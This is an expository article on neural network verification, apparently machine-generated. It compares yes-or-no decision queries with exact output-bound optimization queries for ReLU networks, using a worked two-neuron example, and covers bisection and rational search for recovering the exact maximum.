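# Yes-or-no checks and exact output bounds in neural network verification

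## Two questions about a network's output

Neural network verification means proving, by calculation, that a statement about a trained network's output holds for every input in a set, usually an infinite one. Testing only shows what the network does on the inputs chosen, so good behaviour on ten thousand test inputs doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the next one. Much of the interest in verification comes from uses that need this guarantee, such as steering a car or warning a pilot of a collision.

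A user can ask a verifier, the program that does this work, two kinds of question. The first is whether the output ever exceeds a given limit on a set of inputs, which has a yes-or-no answer. The second is how large the output can get on those inputs, which has a number as its answer. Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*, give an example of the second kind, in which a network steers a car using a camera image and the user wants to know how far the wheel could mistakenly turn if each pixel is wrong by at most 5%. To ask a yes-or-no question instead, an engineer has to choose a limit beforehand, perhaps two degrees, and learns only whether any permitted error turns the wheel further than that. Asking for the number gives the largest mistaken turn without the need to choose a limit.

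### The network, the region and the property

Most of this work concerns ReLU networks. Each neuron in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, using weights learned in training, and adds a constant. It then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer computes another weighted sum but does not apply ReLU. The whole network is a function f, with output f(x) on input x. If a network has several outputs, an extra layer can combine them into the single number of interest. For an image classifier, this number might be the score of a wrong label minus the score of the right one. If the difference is negative, the classifier does not choose that wrong label.

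The *input region* X is the set of inputs that the question covers. It is bounded and closed (it includes its boundary), and it is either a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input, or a polytope, a shape defined by linear inequalities. For example, allowing a 5% error on every pixel gives a box with one dimension per pixel. The choice of region matters because a proof covers only the inputs inside it. A region can also be too large. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, point out that a box around a daytime image that is large enough to contain a night-time one also contains pictures that no camera could take. They instead vary the image along a straight line from a clear frame to the same view in fog, at night or in low sun, so that a single number between 0 and 1 describes the strength of the disturbance.

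The property to prove has the form

f(x) ≤ t for every x in X,

where the number t is the *threshold*. In the steering study the output of interest is the change in steering that the disturbance causes, in either direction, averaged over camera positions along a road. The threshold comes from the width of the lane. A simulated car at 20 miles per hour has 0.668 metres to spare on each side, and by a simple model of its motion it uses them up if it holds a steering error of about 0.84 degrees for 1.85 seconds.

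### The two queries

Researchers call both questions the "verification problem", so giving them separate names avoids confusion. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines the problem as deciding whether any input produces an output that satisfies a given condition. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) defines it as finding the maximum output over a box of inputs.

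A *decision query* is the question of whether some input in X gives an output above t. A "yes" answer means the property fails, and it comes with such an input, called a *witness*, as a counterexample. A "no" answer is a proof that no such input exists, so the property holds.

An *optimization query* is the question what the largest output on X is:

M = max f(x) over all x in X.

This value, the *optimum*, always exists, because f has no jumps and X is closed and bounded, as Dutta, Jha and colleagues note in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). In practice a solver usually works to a tolerance. Dutta and colleagues accept any upper bound that lies no more than a chosen δ above M, and they treat the smallest output in the same way. The interval from the smallest to the largest output is the *output range*. (Another optimization problem looks for the smallest change to an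 input that causes a failure, and so optimizes over the input side.)

Many papers write "SAT" for satisfiable and "UNSAT" for unsatisfiable, and the reader has to check what an input satisfies. At the field's annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the specification describes a counterexample, so "sat" means the network fails. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) uses "SAT" in the opposite sense, for a specification that holds.

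Their example also shows that similar requirements can lead to different forms of query. A steering network must output a negative value, which stands for left, on every image of a left turn. Parameshwaran and Wang express this by requiring the smallest and largest outputs over all left-turn images to lie in the permitted set. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) has a very similar requirement, that the network must never output a strong left turn where the road bends strongly to the right, but treats it as a yes-or-no question about whether the undesired output is possible.

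The competition uses only decision queries. One of its benchmarks is close to the simplest form of such a query. Its networks have two inputs and one output, each input ranges from −2 to 2, and the specification compares the output with a randomly generated number. The direction of the inequality is also random.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take a single input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons, and their difference as the output:

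h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(3x − 2), f(x) = h₁ − h₂.

The first neuron switches on at x = 0 and the second at x = 2/3, which gives three pieces.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 2/3 | x | 0 | x |
| 2/3 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x | 3x − 2 | 2 − 2x |

The output is zero at first, then rises to 2/3 at x = 2/3 and falls back to zero at x = 1. So M = 2/3, and the output range is [0, 2/3].

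At t = 1/2, the answer to the decision query is yes, and x = 0.6 is a witness, with output 0.6. Every other input strictly between 1/2 and 3/4 is also a witness, and a verifier may return whichever it finds first, so the witness shows that the output can exceed 1/2 but doesn't give the maximum output. At t = 3/4 the answer is no, since none of the three pieces rises above 2/3.

The answer would also be "no" at t = 100. The optimum M is more informative because t − M is the margin by which the property holds, here 3/4 − 2/3 = 1/12. At t = 1/2, t − M is −1/6, so the worst violation is 1/6. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues make this point in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), for a version of the problem in which the solver minimizes. They note that verification doesn't require the exact optimum, but that finding it gives the margin as well as the verdict.

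The margin is more useful in some cases than in others, and two cases in the steering study show when it is very useful. On a simulated arterial road, Ghalan and colleagues did not certify one network in fog and another at night. The first network had seen fog in training, and it exceeded the tolerance by about 18% under the worst pattern of fog strengths they found. The second had seen only clear conditions, and the bound on its deviation at night was about 13 times the tolerance. This bound comes from a fast method that can overestimate, so the actual worst deviation may be smaller. "Not certified" is the correct verdict for both networks, but an engineer deciding what to do next would also want to know the margins.

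The small network also shows why the question covers a region. A tester who tried only the two ends, x = −1 and x = 1, would see an output of zero both times and miss the peak. Real steering networks can behave similarly. For the arterial network trained on clear images, the average deviation was 0.69 times the tolerance at full fog but 1.01 times the tolerance at a fog strength of 0.41. In low sun, it was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at a strength of 0.60.

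### Phases and linear programs

A ReLU neuron has two *phases*: it is *active* when its input is zero or more, which it passes on unchanged, and *inactive* when its input is negative, in which case it outputs zero. (An input of exactly zero gives the same output in either phase, so it can be assigned to either.) Once every neuron's phase is fixed, the formula no longer contains a maximum. Each neuron either passes on a weighted sum or outputs zero, so the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The network is therefore linear on all the inputs that share one pattern of phases. Dutta and colleagues add that these inputs form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, because the condition that a neuron's input be positive or negative is a linear inequality once the phases in earlier layers are known.

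This is useful because computers can efficiently solve even large *linear programs*, which are problems of maximizing a linear function subject to linear inequalities. With both neurons of the small network active, the linear program is to maximize 2 − 2x subject to 2/3 ≤ x ≤ 1, which gives 2/3. With only h₁ active, it is to maximize x subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 2/3, which also gives 2/3. With both inactive, the output is 0. M is the largest of these three answers, 2/3.

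The maximum number of patterns doubles with every neuron. Two neurons have at most four patterns, but the fourth, with h₁ inactive and h₂ active, never occurs here because it would need x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 2/3 at once. The ACAS Xu networks, a standard set of test cases that issue collision-avoidance advice to aircraft, have 300 neurons each. Such a network can have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns, too many to solve a linear program for every one.

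The region often fixes a neuron's phase in advance, which rules out many patterns. In a worked example in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, one of four neurons always has an input between 1 and 3, so it is always active. The other three are *unstable*, meaning that their inputs can be negative or positive on the region, so their phases stay open. Both neurons of the small network are unstable on [−1, 1], since their inputs run from −1 to 1 and from −5 to 1. If the region were only [−1, 1/2], the second neuron would always be inactive and could be removed. Unstable neurons make both queries hard, and solvers differ largely in how they treat them. One common method encodes each open phase as a variable that must be 0 or 1.

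### Soundness and completeness

Exact answers take time, so many verifiers compute bounds instead. The crudest method keeps only an interval of possible values for each neuron. In the small network, h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 1, so h₁ − h₂ cannot exceed 1. This bound is loose because reaching it would require h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0 together, whereas h₁ reaches 1 only at x = 1, where h₂ is also 1. The bound is good enough to prove "no" for a threshold of t = 5/4. The right answer for t = 3/4 is also "no", but the bound can't prove it, and a verifier with no other method has to return "unknown". Loose bounds also make the answer to an optimization query less useful. Strong and colleagues imagine learning that a car's most extreme steering angle lies somewhere between −40 and 80 degrees, a range too wide to be much of a basis for guarantees about the car.

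*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) defines two terms for the reliability of a verifier's answers. A verifier is *sound* if a property holds whenever the verifier reports that it holds, so every "no" to a decision query is correct. It is *complete* if it never returns "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. The interval method is sound but incomplete. If a sound and complete verifier always finishes, it always gives the right answer. For an optimization query, the natural counterpart of soundness is an upper bound that never falls below M, and the counterpart of completeness is a method that can lower this bound to M, or to within the tolerance. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) instead calls a verifier complete if it reports every true property as true, a definition that a program that always reported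 "true" would meet.

A program that implements a sound method may still have bugs. A user can check a "yes" by running the network once on the witness, but there is no such simple check for a "no". For an optimum, anyone can confirm that x = 2/3 produces 2/3, but the claim that no input does better needs a proof. The competition's organisers rerun every counterexample on the network itself, and when tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. The input must lie exactly inside the region. If the output satisfies the specification only up to an error of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the result does not count as a refutation of another tool's "unsat". A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. Even so, in 2026 eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect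 or as lacking its counterexample. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs of "unsat" answers as a longer-term goal.

A "no", or a proven upper bound on M, is a theorem about f, which is a function of real numbers. It carries over to the running program only with a further argument about rounding, because a computer runs the network in floating-point arithmetic, where rounding can make the result depend on the order of operations. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which comes out as 0 in double precision (rounding downward) if the computer works from left to right, and as 1 if it does the subtraction first. They built networks with hidden behaviour triggered by such differences in order or precision, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the outputs of the deployed networks correctly. These networks were adversarial by design, so the result is little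 evidence of how often an ordinary network's output violates a proven bound.

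## Converting each question into the other

Once we know the maximum output M over X, we can answer a decision query at any threshold t by comparing t with M, because some input in X gives an output above t exactly when M > t. If some x in X has f(x) > t, then M ≥ f(x) > t. Conversely, if M > t, then any input that produces M is a witness. Similarly, some input in X gives an output of at least t exactly when M ≥ t.

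The second statement depends on some input producing M, which is why the region has to be closed. If the small network's region were −1 ≤ x < 2/3, the output would come arbitrarily close to 2/3 without reaching it. No input would satisfy f(x) ≥ 2/3, even though 2/3 is the least upper bound on the output.

In the other direction, the answer to the decision query is "yes" for every t below M and "no" from M upwards, so M is the smallest threshold with the answer "no". Bisection gets close to M with a few queries, but finding it exactly this way seems to need infinitely many. To confirm a proposed value v, it is enough to have an input with f(x) = v, which shows that M ≥ v, and a "no" at the threshold v, which shows that M ≤ v. In the small network, the input x = 2/3 gives the output 2/3, and the three linear programs of the previous section prove that no output exceeds 2/3.

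A single decision query needs only one of these two facts, and usually a weaker form of it. Any input whose output exceeds t proves a "yes", and any upper bound on M that is at or below t proves a "no". If an optimization stops early, with v as the best output found and u as the proven upper bound, the answer is "yes" for every t < v and "no" for every t ≥ u, while thresholds with v ≤ t < u remain undecided.

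### Ties at the threshold

The strict and non-strict questions have different answers at one threshold only, t = M.

| Threshold t | Does some input give f(x) > t? | Does some input give f(x) ≥ t? |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | yes | yes |
| 2/3 | no | yes |
| 3/4 | no | no |

Confusing strict and non-strict inequalities at t = 2/3 causes two different errors. If the requirement is f(x) ≤ 2/3, which holds, a verifier that searches for f(x) ≥ 2/3 will return x = 2/3 as a counterexample. A user can catch this false alarm by running the network. If the requirement is f(x) < 2/3, which fails at x = 2/3, a verifier that searches for f(x) > 2/3 finds nothing and wrongly reports that the requirement is proved. The second error is worse because the verifier returns no input for the user to check.

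A 2017 paper by Bunel and colleagues contains a mismatch of this kind. It states the property as "output at least zero" but defines a counterexample as an output of at most zero, so an output of exactly zero both satisfies the property and counts as a counterexample. They minimize the output, so low values are the bad ones. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) removes the overlap by requiring the output to be strictly greater than zero.

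Solutions at exactly zero also caused wrong answers in the 2017 experiments. On 500 problems about predicting vehicle collisions, the mixed-integer solvers that only looked for a feasible point stopped as soon as they found a solution with output zero. Some of these solutions were not real counterexamples, because the large constants in the encoding made them appear feasible. The only mixed-integer variant to get every problem right minimized the output and stopped early only when it found a negative value.

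Some verifiers accept only one kind of inequality. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) describes a program that translates verification problems into the forms that 13 different verifiers accept. The program replaces "less than b" with "at most b′", where b′ is the largest representable number below b. This works for floating-point numbers, which have gaps between them. It fails for real numbers, as the paper acknowledges, because a real-valued output can lie between b′ and b, and the translated question would exclude it.

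A tolerance extends the tie from a single value to a range. If a specification asks for an output of at least t and the checker accepts t − τ, two opposite answers can both pass whenever the network's maximum output M satisfies t − τ ≤ M < t. With t = 0.6667 and τ = 0.0001, no input of the small network reaches the threshold, yet x = 2/3 passes the check. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier editions of the verification competition had this problem because they allowed a fixed tolerance on the constraints. One verifier could prove the original property while another returned a counterexample that satisfied only the relaxed constraints.

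### Several conditions, one output

Many properties combine several conditions on several outputs. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the competition's specification language. A query in this language joins comparisons with "and" and "or", and it is satisfiable if some input satisfies all the assertions at once. The language has strict and non-strict comparisons but no way to state an objective. To treat such a query as an optimization, one has to turn the whole property into a single number.

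Bunel and colleagues convert a yes-or-no check into a question about the bound on a single output by adding layers to the end of the network. For one linear condition, a final linear layer computes the difference between the two sides. In the convention used here, where large outputs are bad, the condition holds if this difference is at most zero. For several conditions, further layers take the maximum of the differences if all the conditions must hold ("and"), or the minimum if at least one must hold ("or").

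As an example, let the small network have h₁ as a second output, and take the two conditions f ≤ 1/2 and h₁ ≤ 4/5. The differences are

a = f − 1/2 and b = h₁ − 4/5.

If both conditions must hold at every input, the scalar to maximize is max(a, b). The largest value of a is 1/6, at x = 2/3, and the largest value of b is 1/5, at x = 1. The maximum is therefore 1/5, and the property fails.

If only one of the two conditions needs to hold at each input, the scalar is min(a, b). Between x = 2/3 and x = 1, a = 3/2 − 2x falls and b = x − 4/5 rises. They meet at x = 23/30, where both equal −1/30. On the rest of the region, min(a, b) is at most −2/15. The scalar's maximum is therefore −1/30, so the property holds with a margin of 1/30, even though each condition fails somewhere.

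The "and" property didn't need the extra layer. The largest value of max(a, b) is the larger of the two separate maxima, so two optimization queries, one per condition, give the same result. Separate queries don't work for the "or" property, which fails only if a and b are positive at the same input. The separate maxima, 1/6 and 1/5, are both positive but occur at different inputs. Bunel and colleagues consider it an advantage that their form handles properties with several "or" clauses in one procedure, whereas earlier work split them into separate queries.

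The enlarged network is still a ReLU network, because

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b and min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

In a network where each layer feeds only the next, b has to pass through a ReLU itself without changing. Bunel and colleagues write it as ReLU(b − l) + l, where l is a lower bound on b, so that this neuron is always active. They build the maximum of a longer list from pairs. In the example, a − b simplifies to 3/10 − h₂, and the scalar for "or" is

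f − 1/2 − ReLU(3/10 − h₂).

The new neuron's input ranges from −7/10 to 3/10, so the conversion adds one more unstable neuron. As Bunel and colleagues say, putting a problem in this form does not make it easier to solve.

Shriver and colleagues use a different construction. They describe the forbidden outputs by linear inequalities, give each inequality a neuron that measures by how much the output fails to satisfy it, and add up the results. In the "or" example, with the forbidden outputs f ≥ 1/2 and h₁ ≥ 4/5, the sum is

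S = ReLU(1/2 − f) + ReLU(4/5 − h₁),

and an input is a counterexample exactly when S = 0. The smallest value of S is 1/20, at x = 3/4, so there is no counterexample. If the property had failed, the smallest value would have been exactly zero, however badly it failed. The sum therefore gives the right verdict but not the size of a violation, which Bunel and colleagues' scalar does give. If the forbidden outputs form several polytopes, DNNV creates a separate problem for each. Agate, a tool in the 2026 competition, instead combines all the subproblems into a single model.

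### Why separate output ranges are not enough

Knowing the exact range of each output is not enough to settle every property, because the ranges don't show which values occur together. Take two outputs, y₁ = f and y₂ = f + 0.1. At every input, y₂ is greater than y₁, but this can't be proved from their ranges, [0, 2/3] and [0.1, 23/30], which overlap over most of their length. The ranges allow every point of a rectangle, including y₁ = 2/3 with y₂ = 0.1, while the network produces only the points of a line segment in it.

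This contradicts a claim in the introduction of Dutta and colleagues' 2017 paper. For a classifier with one output per label, they write that a label is possible for some permitted change to the image "if and only if" the product of the ranges contains a point at which that label's output is the largest. A label is indeed impossible if the product contains no such point, because the outputs for any image given that label would be one. But the product can contain such a point even when the label is impossible. In the example, the rectangle contains points with y₁ above y₂, but the first label's output is never the largest for any image in the region. The mistake affects what a user may conclude from several ranges, but not their algorithm, which bounds the range of a single output.

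The valid half is still useful as a quick test. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) certifies a classification when the lower bound on the correct label's output is at least the upper bound on every other label's. In the example, this test fails to certify the second label because its lower bound, 0.1, is less than another label's upper bound, 2/3. Tighter bounds would not help, since these are already exact.

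A better method is to bound the difference between the outputs. Here y₁ − y₂ is −0.1 at every input, so y₂ is always larger. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove that a continuous classifier gives label t the strictly largest output on the whole region if and only if the exact maximum of yᵢ − yₜ is negative for every other label i. This fits the "and" case above, because label t must have a larger output than every other label at every input, and each comparison can be a separate query. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) similarly describes robustness verification as solving an optimization problem and checking that the result is greater than zero.

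Bounding the difference between outputs directly also helps when the bounds are crude. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) merges the comparison of outputs with the network's last linear layer before computing any bounds on them. In the example, the interval method of the previous section puts y₁ between −1 and 1 and y₂ between −0.9 and 1.1, so subtracting the separate bounds gives y₁ − y₂ ≤ 1.9. Subtracting the formulas first cancels h₁ and h₂ and gives a bound of exactly −0.1. The terms rarely cancel so completely. Mao and colleagues show a small network in which the true maximum of the difference is −0.3 but the interval bound is 0.6, so the method can't certify a classification that is robust.

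With three or more labels, bounding each difference separately still does not settle whether a label is *possible*, because the label has to beat all its rivals at the same input. Suppose the label has a constant output of 0 and its two rivals have outputs 1/2 − f and 4/5 − h₁. Its leads over them are then a and b from the earlier example. It beats the first rival by up to 1/6 and the second by up to 1/5, but only the combined scalar min(a, b), which never exceeds −1/30, shows that it never beats both at once.

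### Exact reachable sets

The reachable set keeps the information that the ranges lose. For a ReLU network whose input set is a polytope, the reachable set is a union of polytopes. In *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) compute it exactly, layer by layer. At a layer with n neurons, they split each incoming polytope by which neurons receive positive values. This gives up to 2ⁿ pieces, and the layer maps each piece to a polytope. The network is safe exactly when the final set does not intersect the unsafe region.

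For the small network with outputs (f, h₁), the reachable set has three pieces. Inputs up to 0 give the point (0, 0), inputs from 0 to 2/3 give the segment from (0, 0) to (2/3, 2/3), and inputs from 2/3 to 1 give the segment from (2/3, 2/3) to (0, 1).

Strong and colleagues count the linear programs needed once such a set is available. If the set has k polytopes, finding the largest value of a linear function of the outputs takes k linear programs, one to maximize the function over each polytope. The largest of the k results is the maximum. Checking that all outputs satisfy ℓ linear conditions takes k·ℓ programs, one to maximize the left-hand side of each condition over each polytope. In the example, finding the maximum of f takes three programs, which give 0, 2/3 and 2/3. Checking that f ≤ 1/2 and h₁ ≤ 4/5 both hold takes up to six.

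Strong and colleagues conclude that optimization probably sometimes takes less computation than verification on the same region. The count gives only limited support for this, since it compares one objective with ℓ conditions. With a single condition the numbers are equal, and a check can stop at the first violation, while a maximization has to visit every polytope. The count also depends on the form of the property. If the forbidden outputs form one polytope, as in the "or" example, a single linear program per piece can test whether any of the piece's outputs fall inside it. In that example, the third segment misses the forbidden corner because f = 2/5 where h₁ = 4/5, and f falls from there on. The other two never reach h₁ = 4/5, so they miss it too.

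For large networks, these differences matter less than k, which can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The reachable set contains only outputs, so a program that must return the input that produces the maximum has to record which part of the input region produced each polytope. Strong and colleagues note that not every implementation does this.

### The smallest perturbation that reaches a threshold

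Another common problem is to find the smallest input change that produces a given output. Strong and colleagues give the example of changing an image just enough that a network mistakes a person for a stop sign. In this *minimum-perturbation problem*, the user chooses a starting input x₀ and a threshold t and looks for the smallest radius r such that some input within r of x₀ gives an output of at least t. "Within r" usually means that each input value changes by at most r.

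This problem is the inverse of maximizing the output. Let M(r) be the largest output over inputs in X within radius r of x₀. M(r) can't decrease as r grows, because the larger region contains the smaller one. Some input within r reaches t exactly when M(r) ≥ t, by the equivalence at the start of this section, so the smallest perturbation is the smallest r with M(r) ≥ t.

In the small network with x₀ = 0, the largest output within radius r is r up to r = 2/3, and it stays at 2/3 from there to r = 1. The smallest radius that reaches a threshold t between 0 and 2/3 is therefore t, and no radius reaches a higher threshold. Both problems can be solved by repeatedly checking whether some input within radius r gives an output of at least t. Raising t with r fixed until the answer changes gives the largest output, and raising r with t fixed until the answer changes gives the smallest perturbation.

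Ties matter more here than for the maximum. With the centre at x₀ = −1 and t = 0, the output at the centre is already 0, so the smallest radius that reaches f ≥ 0 is 0. To get f > 0, the input has to pass x = 0, so the radius must exceed 1. Changing ≥ to > therefore moves the answer from 0 to 1, across half the region. A small error in t can have almost the same effect, since a threshold of 0.001 needs a radius of 1.001. Knowing the output to a fine tolerance therefore does not guarantee an accurate radius.

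Strong and colleagues solve the problem directly, using an exact reachable set that records where each polytope came from. They map the outputs of interest back to the inputs that produce them, which also form a union of polytopes, and find the point nearest to x₀ in each input polytope. A decision verifier can instead test one radius after another. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) keeps a lower and an upper bound on the critical radius and narrows the gap between them with each answer, while a query that times out changes neither bound. The 2024 work on MaxPool networks also searches over radii, but with the incomplete test that compares separate ranges. When that test fails at some radius, a counterexample may or may not exist there, so the search finds a radius that is certainly safe but no upper limit on how large a safe radius could be.

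## Recovering the optimum from repeated yes-or-no answers

Bisection needs a decision verifier and an interval [l, u] that contains M. Each step asks a decision query at the midpoint m = (l + u)/2. A "yes" means that M > m, so m becomes the new lower end. A "no" means that M ≤ m, so m becomes the new upper end. The interval halves either way, so its length after k queries is (u − l)/2ᵏ, and getting it down to ε or less takes

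⌈log₂((u − l)/ε)⌉

queries, where the brackets mean rounding up.

For the small network, l can be 0, the output at x = −1, and u can be 1, the bound from the interval method. With ε = 1/100, the formula gives log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64, which rounds up to seven queries.

| Query | Threshold | Answer | Interval afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | yes | [1/2, 1] |
| 2 | 3/4 | no | [1/2, 3/4] |
| 3 | 5/8 | yes | [5/8, 3/4] |
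| 4 | 11/16 | no | [5/8, 11/16] |
| 5 | 21/32 | yes | [21/32, 11/16] |
| 6 | 43/64 | no | [21/32, 43/64] |
| 7 | 85/128 | yes | [85/128, 43/64] |

The last interval has length 1/128. Each further decimal digit of precision takes three or four more queries. Strong and colleagues bisect until the gap is below 10⁻⁴, which requires 14 queries when starting from an interval of length 1.

This bisection never tests 2/3, because every midpoint is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two. Testing M itself would not end the search either. If M were 1/2, the first query would return "no" and set u = 1/2, and every later query would return "yes" and move l closer to 1/2. Stout (1982) gives the general reason in *Searching and Encoding for Infinite Ordered Sets*. In a set such as the rational numbers, where no element has an immediate neighbour, identifying x by finitely many comparisons requires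 asking both "is it at most x?" and "is it less than x?". Strong and colleagues note that bisection does always stop if the bounds are floating-point numbers.

### From a short interval to the exact value

Bisection can still find M exactly if M belongs to a known list of candidates with gaps between them. Such a list exists whenever the weights and the limits of the region are rational numbers, as all floating-point numbers are.

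M is the value of the linear program for at least one phase pattern. A linear program over a bounded region reaches its maximum at a vertex, a corner where enough constraints hold with equality to fix every variable. In *Lecture 11* of an algorithms course, Goemans (2008) uses Cramer's rule to write each coordinate of the vertex as a ratio of two determinants, with the same denominator for every coordinate. If the coefficients are whole numbers, so are the determinants, and Goemans shows that the numerators and the denominator are all below 2ᴸ, where L is at most the number of bits needed to write the linear program down. Any program with rational coefficients can be given whole-number ones by multiplying each constraint by a common denominator of its coefficients.

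For a network, the linear program can include the output and the value of every neuron as variables. M is then a coordinate of a vertex, so its absolute value is a fraction p/q with p and q below 2ᴸ, and 2L bits are enough to write both numbers. This choice of variables also keeps the program's size in proportion to the network's, since the weights of different layers are never multiplied together. The largest L over all patterns gives a bound that holds whichever pattern contains the maximum.

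The gaps follow from a short calculation. If a/b and c/d are different fractions with denominators of at most D, then

|a/b − c/d| = |ad − bc|/(bd) ≥ 1/D²,

because ad − bc is a whole number other than zero. Bisection establishes that l < M ≤ u (if l starts below M), so once the interval is no longer than 1/D², it contains only one candidate.

With D = 10 for the small network, the candidates are at least 1/100 apart. The seven queries above left an interval of length 1/128, from 85/128 to 43/64, which is short enough to contain only one candidate. We can find it by trying each denominator q in turn until there is a whole number between 85q/128 and 43q/64. For q = 1 the limits are 0.664 and 0.672, for q = 2 they are 1.328 and 1.344, and for q = 3 they are 1.992 and 2.016, which have 2 between them. So M = 2/3.

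Trying every denominator is slow when D is large, but continued fractions give the same result quickly. Here 1/M lies between 1.488 and 1.506, so it is 1 plus a remainder between 0.488 and 0.506. The reciprocal of that remainder lies between 1.977 and 2.048, and the simplest number in this range is 2. So M = 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3.

D = 10 is larger than necessary. The linear pieces of the small network meet or end only at x = −1, 0, 2/3 and 1, so no denominator above 3 can occur. Four queries would have been enough, since 2/3 is the only fraction in [5/8, 11/16] with a denominator of at most 3.

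Computer scientists call this problem *rational search*. Papadimitriou, in *Efficient Search for Rationals*, and Reiss, in *Rational Search*, published algorithms for it in 1979, and Stout credits both with showing its relevance to linear programming. The algorithm of Kwek and Mehlhorn (2003), in *Optimal Search for Rationals*, identifies a fraction between 0 and 1 with denominator at most D using at most 2 log₂ D comparisons plus a constant. Weyers and Vinodchandran (2026), in *Fast Rational Search via Stern-Brocot Tree*, describe its two phases, also used above, as binary search down to an interval of length 1/D² followed by continued fractions. Only the constant can be improved, because the number of distinct fractions of this kind grows in proportion to D², and a yes-or-no answer is not guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining candidates.

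Weyers and Vinodchandran also handle the case where D is unknown. Their algorithm tries simple fractions before complicated ones and needs at most 2.5849 log₂ n + 2 comparisons, where n is the larger of the answer's numerator and denominator. For the small network, it would try 1, 1/2 and 2/3 and then stop, provided it can recognise equality. Recognising equality takes both a strict and a non-strict query.

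### Why practice stops at a tolerance

In theory, exact recovery needs a modest number of queries. Since M lies between −2ᴸ and 2ᴸ, and the final interval must be no longer than 2⁻²ᴸ, 3L + 1 queries are always enough. But L can be very large for a real network. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs, which makes 13,000 weights. At 32 bits each, the weights alone take 416,000 bits, so a bound based on the length of the program exceeds a million queries. Better estimates of the determinants would lower this figure, but there is little reason to expect M to be a simple fraction when the weights come from training.

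Floating-point precision limits the search much earlier. A double-precision number has 53 significant bits, so after roughly fifty halvings the verifier can no longer represent the next midpoint. Solvers that allow small constraint violations stop giving reliable answers well before that. Most users therefore choose a tolerance and accept an interval as the answer.

### Using more of each answer

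Plain bisection ignores some of the information in a "yes". The witness x has an output f(x) greater than m, so the lower end can rise to f(x) instead of m. Computing f(x) takes one run of the network. If the verifier answers the first query in the example with x = 0.6, the interval becomes [0.6, 1] rather than [1/2, 1]. Sebastiani and Tomasi (2014), in *Optimization Modulo Theories with Linear Rational Costs*, point out that the range can then shrink by more than half. The limit on the number of queries still holds, because the range never shrinks by less than half.

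A "no" can also lower the upper end of the interval past the midpoint if the verifier outputs enough of its proof. Sebastiani and Tomasi call this *tightening*. In one of their examples, restated here for maximization, the constraints imply that the output is at most 1, but the search starts with the range 0 to 16. Plain bisection lowers the upper end to 8, 4, 2 and then 1. With tightening, the solver refutes the threshold 8 and then computes how far the threshold can fall before the same contradiction disappears, which lowers the upper end directly to 1.

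### Searching upwards

Sherlock, a tool by Dutta and colleagues, uses decision queries without bisecting. It starts from an input in the region and improves it by local search until it finds no further gain. If the output is then v, it checks whether any input gives an output of at least v + δ, where δ is the chosen tolerance. If the answer is yes, the query returns a witness, and the local search restarts from it. If the answer is no, the procedure ends with v + δ as the upper bound on M.

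The local search relies on the network being linear within each phase pattern. At the current input, Sherlock computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the output rises fastest, and solves a linear program for the best input with the same pattern. That input lies either on the edge of the region or on a boundary with other patterns, and the next step may continue into a neighbouring pattern. The search stops when the gain or the step becomes too small, or after a set number of steps. It may stop far below M, but the proof requires only that the search never lowers the output.

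Every "yes" raises the best output found by at least δ, and that output cannot exceed M, so there can be only finitely many "yes" answers. When the answer is "no", v is the output of an actual input and no input produces an output of v + δ or more, so v ≤ M < v + δ. The returned bound is therefore above M by at most δ.

If u₀ is the output at the starting input, Dutta and colleagues bound the number of steps by

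⌈(M − u₀)/δ⌉.

This count is one too low when M − u₀ is an exact multiple of δ, because it leaves out the final query, which returns "no". For example, a search that starts at the maximum has M − u₀ = 0 but still needs one query to prove that no higher value is possible.

On the small network with δ = 1/100, suppose the search starts at x = 0.3. Only h₁ is active there, and the linear program over 0 ≤ x ≤ 2/3 moves the input to x = 2/3. One query, at 2/3 + 1/100, returns "no" and ends the search. If the search starts at x = −0.5 instead, the output is flat, so the local search makes no progress. The first query, at 1/100, returns "yes". If the witness is x = 0.9, both neurons are active, and the linear program for that pattern also leads to x = 2/3. The second query, at 2/3 + 1/100, returns "no".

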